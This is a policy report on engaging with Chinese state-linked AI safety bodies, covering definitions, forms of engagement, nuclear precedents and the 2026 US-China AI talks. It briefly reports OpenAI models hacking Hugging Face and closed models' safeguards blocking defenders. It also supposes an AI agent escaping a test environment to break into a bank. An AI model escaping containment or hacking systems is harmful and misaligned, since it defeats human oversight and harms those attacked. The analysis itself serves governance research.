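# Engaging with China's Government-Backed AI Safety Institutions: Benefits, Harms and the Choice of Partners

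## Chinese AI safety bodies, and what it means to engage with them

Several institutions with ties to the Chinese government study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They include state-funded research laboratories, a think tank inside a ministry, standards committees and university institutes. Some test AI models, some write technical standards, and some speak for China at international meetings. Governments, companies, universities and non-profits outside China ("outside actors" in this report) have to decide whether to work with them. The decision is awkward because some of these institutions also build up China's AI industry or help to enforce the country's censorship.

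Writers on these institutions usually compare them with the AI safety institute (AISI), a type of government body that the United Kingdom and the United States introduced in November 2023.

### What an AI safety institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, as technical bodies inside government with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an institute cannot order a company to hand over a model or keep it off the market, so it depends on companies agreeing to give access. Araujo and colleagues think government status helped the institutes get that access, since a company that refused might invite stricter rules.

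They list three core functions: research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly practical and centres on safety evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous area. An evaluation might measure whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Standards work turns such tests into procedures that companies and other agencies can follow. Cooperation means bringing governments, firms and scientists together, at home and abroad. Evaluations are part of all three functions, because a good test can serve as the benchmark in a standard and also gives two governments something definite to exchange.

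Not every AISI does all of this. Japan's institute planned to adopt other institutes' tests and do no research and development of its own. The EU's AI Office, unlike the others, regulates a whole market, but it also represents the EU at the institutes' meetings. What a body does is therefore a better guide than its name when looking for similar institutions in China.

Both founding institutes have since changed their names. The British one, now the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and tests leading models before their public release. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI has $10 million a year and no permanent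 head. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says that CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The American institute's technical work continues. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before deployment. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Still, the institute is now a small office with unsettled leadership, which matters when people cite it as the kind of body China lacks.

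### Why outsiders had to ask whom to talk to

China had no national AISI in 2023 or 2024, though it attended the meetings where the idea spread. A vice minister of science and technology led its delegation to the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed the resulting declaration. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, it did not sign the statement in which governments committed to a network of AISIs. That network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among its ten members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

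Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written at the time of the San Francisco meeting, gave three explanations for the gap. Chinese institutions were competing to lead on AI safety. Copying an Anglo-American model would look bad for a country that wanted to lead itself. And Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute to join a group and then not being invited.

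Of the three explanations, the rivalry has the most evidence. The city governments of Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body, and the Beijing one shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had also reported that several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance (Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). The other two explanations are reasonable guesses about what officials felt, but DigiChina heard similar ones in private and concluded that the back story was unclear.

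As a result, foreign officials had no obvious organisation to contact. They had to work out which Chinese organisation had the technical knowledge, which had influence with the leadership, and whether any had both. Elmgren and Guest pointed out that time spent on several bodies of doubtful influence leaves less time for a closer relationship with the one that matters.

Elmgren and Guest had tried to answer the question in a longer study, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024). They searched Chinese government documents, Chinese-language search results and English-language reporting for institutions that met two conditions. The institution had to perform at least one of the three AISI functions, and it had to be part of the Chinese government or close to it. If safety was a sideline for the institution, it needed more than one piece of work on that function to qualify. They called such an institution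 a "counterpart". This report uses the word in the same sense, which does not imply that anyone should work with the institution. It calls a counterpart a "partner" only once an outside actor has chosen to work with it on a stated matter.

In February 2025 China did present an official equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It is a network of eight existing institutions, several of which were already on Elmgren and Guest's list. DigiChina could not establish at the time of the launch who, if anyone, led the network, so it remained unclear whom to talk to.

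### One word for safety and security

An outsider who has found someone to talk to still faces an ambiguity in the name of the subject. Mandarin uses one word, ānquán (安全), for both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for national security, cybersecurity and AI safety, and translators render it differently. The Chinese standards writers who drew up rules for generative AI services chose the English title "Basic security requirements" themselves. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) renders the same word as "safety" in most places in its translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*.

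Senior Chinese Communist Party leaders have said for years that AI must be ānquán, reliable and controllable. If ānquán is translated as "safe", the phrase is about engineering, and means that AI systems should do what their makers intend and that the makers should be able to stop them. If it is translated as "secure", the whole phrase changes meaning, and "controllable" means that the state should be in control. The threats then include foreign powers. Sheehan judged from the context that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems.

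If a joint statement includes that phrase, two delegations can sign it in good faith without agreeing on anything. The British officials might believe that China has accepted the need to test for loss of human control, while the Chinese officials believe that Britain has accepted a state's authority over AI within its borders.

Observers may have misread a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The pledge concerned AI ānquán, which its English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the US on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) called the convergence imagined. The pledge mentioned "red-teaming", which means testing a model with hostile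 or awkward questions to see whether its answers are safe. Colville found that Chinese standards for red-teaming require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to the standards. The final national standard for generative AI services, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates, took effect on 1 November 2025.

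Colville's evidence establishes that many of the signatories knew a political meaning of ānquán and had helped write it into rules, but not that the pledge had only that meaning. Some evidence suggests otherwise. The Party's decision of July 2024 on economic and social policy called for oversight of AI ānquán in a passage about disasters, food and drug safety and biosecurity. Concerns about AI-generated content appeared in a separate section, from which Sheehan inferred that the call was about large-scale threats to the public. A year later a Chinese standards body issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, it expresses both the Party's usual concern with information content and growing worry about abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

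Chinese institutions use the word both ways, sometimes within one document. An outsider therefore learns very little from hearing that a counterpart "works on AI ānquán", and much more from seeing its list of risks or, better still, its test questions.

Long-running dialogue can also help, though slowly. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of talks between American and Chinese experts, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event recalled that participants noticed early that their lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other, so they began a glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China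 AI dialogue* reports that for the first six terms, they compared definitions already published by each government's agencies rather than seeking a common one. At a two-day session on AI risk in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms and exchanged definitions for nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). This is slow progress, but seeing how the two sides' definitions differ is probably more useful to a negotiator than having a single definition that everyone can accept.

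### What counts as engagement

Engagement here means any deliberate contact on AI safety between an outside actor and a counterpart, from attending a conference to running joint tests. At least one party must share something with the other, even if only an opinion. The definition excludes chance meetings and contracts for computing services, which are not about safety.

Engagement can take the form of coordination or collaboration, which diplomats tend to conflate. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, define coordination as parties acknowledging shared views, or agreeing to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel", and collaboration as pursuing a shared goal jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which 27 nations and the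 EU affirmed a common intent without undertaking joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the British and American institutes. They acknowledge that scholars have not settled on these terms, but the distinction is useful because parties can coordinate without seeing each other's work, which is hard to avoid when they collaborate. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", a phrase that could serve as a short definition of coordination.

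Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, such as the intergovernmental dialogue on AI that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch. Track 2 talks are between unofficial experts, as in the Brookings and Tsinghua talks. Track 1.5 talks include both groups. The 2024 San Francisco meetings somewhat resembled this format, since individual Chinese experts met with government institutes.

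These labels fit China imperfectly. According to work cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the Party extensively controls university administration, staffing and research priorities. An "unofficial" professor from Beijing may therefore be closer to the state than one from Boston is. This is useful because what the professor hears may reach officials, but the professor may also have less freedom to depart from the official line.

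### A ladder of contact

Forms of engagement differ most in what the parties exchange. The table lists seven forms, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Step | What passes between the parties |
|---|---|
| Attending a conference | Public talks, introductions, a degree of recognition for the host |
| Signing a joint statement | Agreed wording, with each signatory's name beside the others' |
| Regular expert dialogue | Private views, definitions, a sense of what each government might accept |
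| Joint standards work | Draft text, and the reasons for preferring one requirement to another |
| Exchange of test methods | Question sets, scoring rules, software, tricks for getting a model to show its full abilities |
| Joint testing of models | Access to a model, raw results, a view of how the other team works |
| Sharing sensitive findings | Specific knowledge of the harm a model can do or of how its safeguards fail |

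The lower steps are already common. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, held a dedicated AI safety forum at its 2023 and 2024 conferences, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western scientists, combine two steps. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that the first three meetings led to joint statements expressing strong concern about AI risks.

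Further up, a single step can cover very different activities, as work on standards shows. In November 2026 the American institute published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comment until February 22. Commenting on a published draft shares hardly any information that was not already public. But two committees that write a standard together have to explain to each other why a threshold is set at a given level, and the explanation may reveal more than the threshold.

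How much sharing gives away varies even more for test methods. The British institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so giving a Chinese laboratory a copy would provide nothing it could not download. Scale keeps the DualChem questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability they are meant to test. Sharing the questions would therefore risk losing most of the test's value.

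The members of the AISI network had these upper steps in mind for one another from the start. Their founding statement mentions sharing relevant information and "exchanging or codeveloping" evaluations, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Even among members, the top step is limited. By its first public trends report, the British institute had tested more than 30 models and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

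The order in the table is only a tendency. Joint testing ranks three steps above expert dialogue, but two institutes running a published benchmark together on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) would give away less than one indiscreet expert at a private dinner. The ranking also reflects the sensitivity of the information exchanged, not its political weight. A joint statement has no technical content, yet it is the only item in the list that both governments can show publicly.

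### Borderline cases

People would disagree about whether citing a Chinese benchmark counts as engagement. Shanghai AI Lab, another state-backed laboratory, has published SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers toxic content as well as help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A Canadian researcher who runs those tests and cites the paper has had no contact with the laboratory, so under the definition used here this is not engagement, even if the citation helps the laboratory's reputation. If the same researcher writes to the laboratory about a faulty question and gets a reply, that is engagement, at a very modest level. Using a benchmark without contact carries its own risk, because ānquán covers both safety and security. The "safety and values" category in FlagEval, the Beijing academy's testing platform, includes both help with cyberattacks and content that is "harmful to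 the national image", so anyone who adopts the whole category also adopts the test for national image.

Testing a Chinese open-weight model without asking its maker is not engagement either. In 2025, China Media Project asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock praise for government policy and named no programmes, while Alibaba's named some and also praised the policy. None of the companies had to agree to the test or even know about it. The sample was small, with only a handful of questions, but the exercise shows how much an outsider can find out alone. If the testers had sent their results to the companies before publication and asked for a response, that would have been contact. Whether it also counted as engagement in the strict sense would depend on how close the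 company was to the government, since an ordinary commercial developer is not a counterpart.

Sitting on the same United Nations panel is harder to classify. Bucknall and colleagues mention the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI as a place where academics take part in policy-making. Suppose a British professor and the head of a Chinese AI safety institution both sit on such a body. Neither chose the other, but both accepted their seats, and if the panel deals with AI safety, they will discuss it and sign common text. That contact is deliberate, so it counts as engagement, at about the level of a joint statement. The Chinese member's institution is still not the professor's partner, because nobody chose it as one. A person can therefore engage with a counterpart without having judged that counterpart suitable, and critics and defenders of such panels often talk past each other on this point.

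### Four questions in place of one

Whether engagement helps or harms depends on the partner, the topic, the form it takes and the alternative it is compared with. There is no general answer, because "engagement" covers everything from a courtesy meeting in Beijing to sharing a file on how to defeat a model's safeguards.

The choice of partner matters because Chinese institutions do different things. The Cyberspace Administration of China censors the internet and reviews generative AI products before companies may offer them to the public. A university policy institute does neither, so an argument against contact with one may not apply to the other. The subject matters because a glossary and a test of whether a model will help with chemical weapons convey different information, even when the same two people discuss them. The form of engagement includes the step on the ladder, the choice between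 coordination and collaboration, and the choice of track. An outside actor can move down a step, or from joint to parallel work, without changing the partner or the subject.

The comparison is the easiest of the four to leave out. A joint project has to be judged against what both sides could do without it. An outside actor who declines to work with a Chinese laboratory can still download its models, read its standards in translation, use its published tests, pursue the same research separately or approach a different institution. The Chinese laboratory can still read whatever foreigners publish. Supporters of a joint project tend to compare it with no contact at all, and opponents with a world in which the counterpart learns nothing, but in most cases neither is the real alternative.

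## The arguments that engagement helps, and the record so far

There are four arguments for working with Chinese AI safety institutions. The first is that some AI risks cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone. The second is that contact spreads ideas that change Chinese policy. The third is that contact teaches outsiders things about Chinese AI that they would not otherwise learn. The fourth is that people who already know each other can act faster in a crisis. A reader can accept one argument and reject the rest, and each supports a different kind of engagement. Learning about China's plans, for instance, requires conversation but not joint testing.

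### Risks that cross borders

Severe AI risks are large-scale harms such as help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Hardly anyone disputes that such harms can cross borders. Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that people can misuse a powerful model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether it was made in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Chinese experts with government connections make similar arguments. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from the newsletter of the Beijing research group Concordia AI, collects several of their views. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, worried that AI could give non-state groups new ways to attack, and thought the two countries should work on narrow problems that clearly put both at risk.

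In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for download. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead (Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

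The argument's weak point is its assumption that a shared risk requires a shared response. Each government can regulate its own developers without talking to the other, and if both did, much of the danger would go away. A government may also decide that its best protection is to stay ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the American side in the AI talks with China, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

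A government needs the other side's cooperation to find out whether both sides' tests catch the same dangers, and to get warning of an accident in a foreign laboratory. Open-weight models are another reason for contact, because a criminal will choose whichever country's model has the weaker safeguards, and strict rules in the other country will not help. These are good arguments for comparing test methods and setting up an alert system, but much weaker arguments for joint research, because most of the protection would come from what each government does at home.

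### How far the nuclear precedents carry over

Supporters of engagement often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on safety while aiming missiles at each other. They usually have two cases in mind.

A Permissive Action Link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because many of its weapons were at allied bases in Europe, where a rogue officer or a thief might have got hold of one. It later shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so a better lock on a Soviet warhead served American interests even if Moscow gave nothing in return.

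The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 required much closer contact. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US had not ratified it, and American officials doubted that distant seismometers could show whether Soviet tests stayed under the limit. In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured burying a cable close to the bomb and timing how fast the shock wave crushed it. In 1990 the governments agreed on verification rules that allowed such on-site measurements, and the treaty came into force. Unofficial cooperation had begun earlier, in 1986, when an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk.

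The nuclear lock is a good precedent for AI safety measures that, like the lock, do not make the underlying technology more powerful and do not require the giver to trust the receiver. Advice on protecting a model's trained parameters from theft has both properties, and so do some published safety tests. Much other AI safety work does not, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The closest precedent for China itself is a refusal to share even the lock. According to later press accounts, China asked for help with the technology in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about the design of American weapons.

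The joint experiment is a poorer fit. It measured one physical quantity, the energy of an explosion, against a limit that both governments had accepted fourteen years earlier. AI has no agreed limit, and a model's score on a dangerous task depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its full ability. Both governments also owned their bombs, whereas private companies own most advanced AI models. The superpowers already had a treaty and needed a way to check it, while most proposals for joint AI testing are made in the hope that measuring together will lead to an agreement later. It might, but the 1988 experiment is not evidence that it would.

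### From foreign meetings to a Chinese institution

The claim that contact changes Chinese policy is the most ambitious of the four, and its best evidence is the history of CnAISDA. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstructed that history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

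Some technical experts in China were concerned about catastrophic AI risks by the late 2010s, before the foreign meetings. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who also advises the State Council, China's cabinet, chaired the body. The binding rules of the next two years, however, mostly governed what recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots could show the public.

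In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading Chinese academics and business figures signed it. That October, prominent Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and signed a letter calling for coordinated global action. One of the main conveners was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. A second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction.

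The Bletchley summit took place a few days after the Oxford letter. China signed the summit's declaration, which mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, and the Chinese delegation was present when Britain and the US announced their institutes.

In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel at the Beijing Academy's conference, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". In a September talk at the United Nations, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA, whose Chinese name is almost the same, appeared five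 months later at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

### What shows that contact was the cause

The order of events does not establish that one caused another, but some details support a causal link. Yao and Xue signed IDAIS statements, and Zeng signed the extinction statement and advised the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned after Bletchley. All three then helped to build CnAISDA. The institution's form is stronger evidence. No country had an AI safety institute before November 2023, and CnAISDA introduced itself as China's version of one. Its launch document lists evaluation, research and standard-setting as the work of such institutes, which is close to the British institute's original description of its functions. Chinese experts seem unlikely to have arrived at this form without the foreign example.

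The launch document's wording also recalls IDAIS. The document calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and early warning of AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". I would not give too much weight to the phrase "risks and red lines", though.

 "Red line" is a stock expression in Chinese policy writing, and officials use it for everything from farmland to pollution.

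The link to the Third Plenum is the weakest in the chain, but it matters most because the Party leadership itself set a goal there. The decision does not specify which AI risks the new system should address. Sheehan inferred from the surrounding passage about public safety that it meant large-scale threats, but the official explainer gave the risks as employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". An official in Jiangsu Province wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology", but the leadership may not share a provincial official's reading. Singer and colleagues do not trace the passage to any particular foreign meeting.

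Scientists who sign a foreign letter about extinction are mostly people who were already worried, so their signatures are poor evidence that contact persuaded anyone. Contact could, however, improve their standing at home. Singer and colleagues think the foreign forums made AI safety legitimate as a possible policy priority, though one ranked below economic growth. That mechanism is plausible, since a professor with a place at an international summit has something to offer a ministry.

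The main rival explanation is that Beijing only wanted to take part in international discussions. Singer and colleagues accept much of this, writing that the government's backing for CnAISDA probably came mainly from "aspirations for global participation". The association made its debut abroad, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

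If Beijing wanted only a seat, little should have changed inside China, but if the ideas had influence, testing and rules should have followed even where foreigners weren't looking. Some things did change. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI whose official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Shanghai AI Lab has since built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Concordia AI counted roughly 60% more Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to a column carried by Jewish World Review.

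But Chinese models also became much more capable in this period, and a country with more dangerous models has its own reasons to test them, so the domestic changes do not establish that engagement caused them. Contact very probably shaped the form of China's institution and gave a group of worried experts more influence, but nothing in this history shows that it led the government to hold back a model. The rival explanation, that Beijing wanted a seat, is also compatible with engagement having helped modestly, because that wish gave those experts an argument that officials already wanted to hear.

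### What outsiders learn from contact

A more self-interested argument is that talks with China on AI risk would serve US national security even if they achieved nothing else. Former American officials made this argument at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu described dialogue as "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including what has worked and what has failed. In her view, refusing to talk would keep the US from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

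If one side uses meetings to look for the other's weaknesses, the other will notice and send people who reveal nothing. Chinese participants can also use the same meetings to learn about American weaknesses. Outsiders can already learn a lot without meetings, from downloaded models and published standards.

Conversation is most useful for learning about intentions, which can't be found online. The official talks in Geneva in May 2024, which most people remember as a failure, are an example. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the US to lift its export controls. The Americans learned from this that Beijing saw AI safety talks partly as a way to get chips. One meeting was enough to learn that, but finer questions, such as which risks Chinese officials find believable, take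 repeated meetings with the same people. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security to discuss why contact should continue through periods of rivalry.

### Contacts made before a crisis

Supporters also want contacts in place before anyone needs them. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this case. Xiao Qian makes the same argument by pointing to a specific danger, that one country's malfunctioning AI system could look to the other like a deliberate attack.

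Suppose an AI agent escapes an American company's test environment and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators see an intrusion from American servers and have a few hours to advise their leaders whether the US government is behind it. A message from Washington could explain what happened, but Washington would send the same message if it were behind the attack. To judge whether the message is true, the Chinese side needs technical details and people who can assess them. It would help if those people had dealt with the American engineers before and knew how they worked. This is a better argument for regular contact between experts than for a telephone line alone.

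The history of US-China crisis communication is discouraging. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended several military dialogues. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to withdraw contact when relations are bad, which is when a crisis is most likely. An AI accident might go differently, because the country whose system caused it would have a strong reason to call, though it is less certain that the other side would answer.

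### What the official talks have produced

The leaders first agreed to official AI talks at their November 2023 meeting in California. *AI Safety in China #5*, an earlier issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, noted that the agenda could include the "risks of advanced AI systems". Five meetings since then have produced some result or were meant to.

| Meeting | In writing | Only said |
|---|---|---|
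| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts from each government, no joint text | The exchange itself, in private |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments' accounts: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further of note on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Chinese foreign ministry: the governments will hold talks on AI | Bessent: the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state groups |
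| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments: a channel for AI incidents, and a dialogue in November | Trump: leave AI "exactly where it is" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chinese account: Xi's call for coordination on AI risks | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions that use AI |

**Geneva and Lima.** Singer says the Geneva talks brought no meaningful progress, while Concordia AI, in its newsletter, credits them with the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima six months later. The US, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and American officials had been urging China to do the same, so for Washington the Lima statement changed only what China was willing to say. The statement has no means of verification and does not cover other uses of AI in nuclear forces, such as early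 warning. Still, it put a Chinese president on record about a specific use of AI. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua CISS scholar, has proposed extending it to Russia, Britain and France and adding more detailed rules for assessing risk.

Two years later, Geneva was still the only round of official AI talks, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written just before the Beijing summit in May 2026. Mythos is a model that Anthropic released in April 2026, and its ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials in both countries. If that alarm revived the talks, earlier contacts deserve less of the credit.

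The two governments described the May summit in Beijing differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Yet Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but they started in September, after about eighteen weeks.

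Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September talks took place in New York, during a round of trade negotiations between Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI. Days later, Xi visited the White House. Both governments then confirmed in writing that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This is the most concrete result so far because the two governments' accounts match.

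They match only in outline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's official English-language reports kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording is trivial, but it shows how one government can announce an agreement that the other does not act on.

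The week before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The day after the leaders met, he instead announced an agreement on military AI. He described it in several ways in the same television interview, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second wording is narrower and might not cover a drone's choice of target, whereas the first would cover even its choice of route.

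China's written account does not contain either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's recommendation that the two countries strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Until a text is published, the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's description of it.

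Public reporting does not establish whether the November dialogue took place as a separate session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the September round took place within trade talks, so officials may count discussions around the summit as the session. The governments have also agreed to build an incident channel, but nothing public shows that it works. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

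The choice of negotiators is another reason for caution. The Geneva talks went badly because the delegations wanted to discuss different things. In 2026 finance and trade officials have led the talks, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington. The US tightened those controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Singer recommends rejecting any deal that trades chips for safety promises and keeping the talks to extreme risks, but that will be difficult if the two people leading them are also negotiating tariffs.

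### The cost of refusing, and the sceptics' reply

The two years without official talks give some idea of what is lost by refusing them. Chinese research on severe risks grew during that time and unofficial dialogues continued, so the lack of official talks evidently did not end Chinese interest in the subject. What was lost was mainly readiness. When Mythos appeared, the two governments had no regular meeting at which to discuss it, and after they agreed to talk, they took four more months to begin. Nobody can point to a disaster that earlier talks would have prevented, but a delay of months would matter a great deal if attackers were already using the next alarming model.

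A country that refuses to engage also leaves others to work with these institutions without it. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Those who stay away have no say in what such bodies adopt. But the new organisation also weakens one argument for engagement, because a government with its own international forum has less need to change its behaviour to join someone else's.

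Sceptics reply that talk without obligations changes nothing, and much of the record supports them. None of the published results requires either government to test a model, share a finding or report a particular kind of accident. Both governments were willing to discuss risk as long as doing so did not slow their AI development. Lee (2026) observed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed in Washington to slow anything down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Trump attacked efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy".

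The objection is strongest against the hope that dialogue will persuade either country to show restraint, because talking does not remove the fear of falling behind. It is weaker against an incident channel. A country that has lost control of an AI system already wants to warn the other before the other retaliates, so it needs a working line and someone competent to answer. Similarly, the Soviet Union needed no treaty to benefit from better locks on its nuclear weapons. Comparing test methods falls between these cases, since each side can gain without a binding promise but has an incentive to withhold its best methods.

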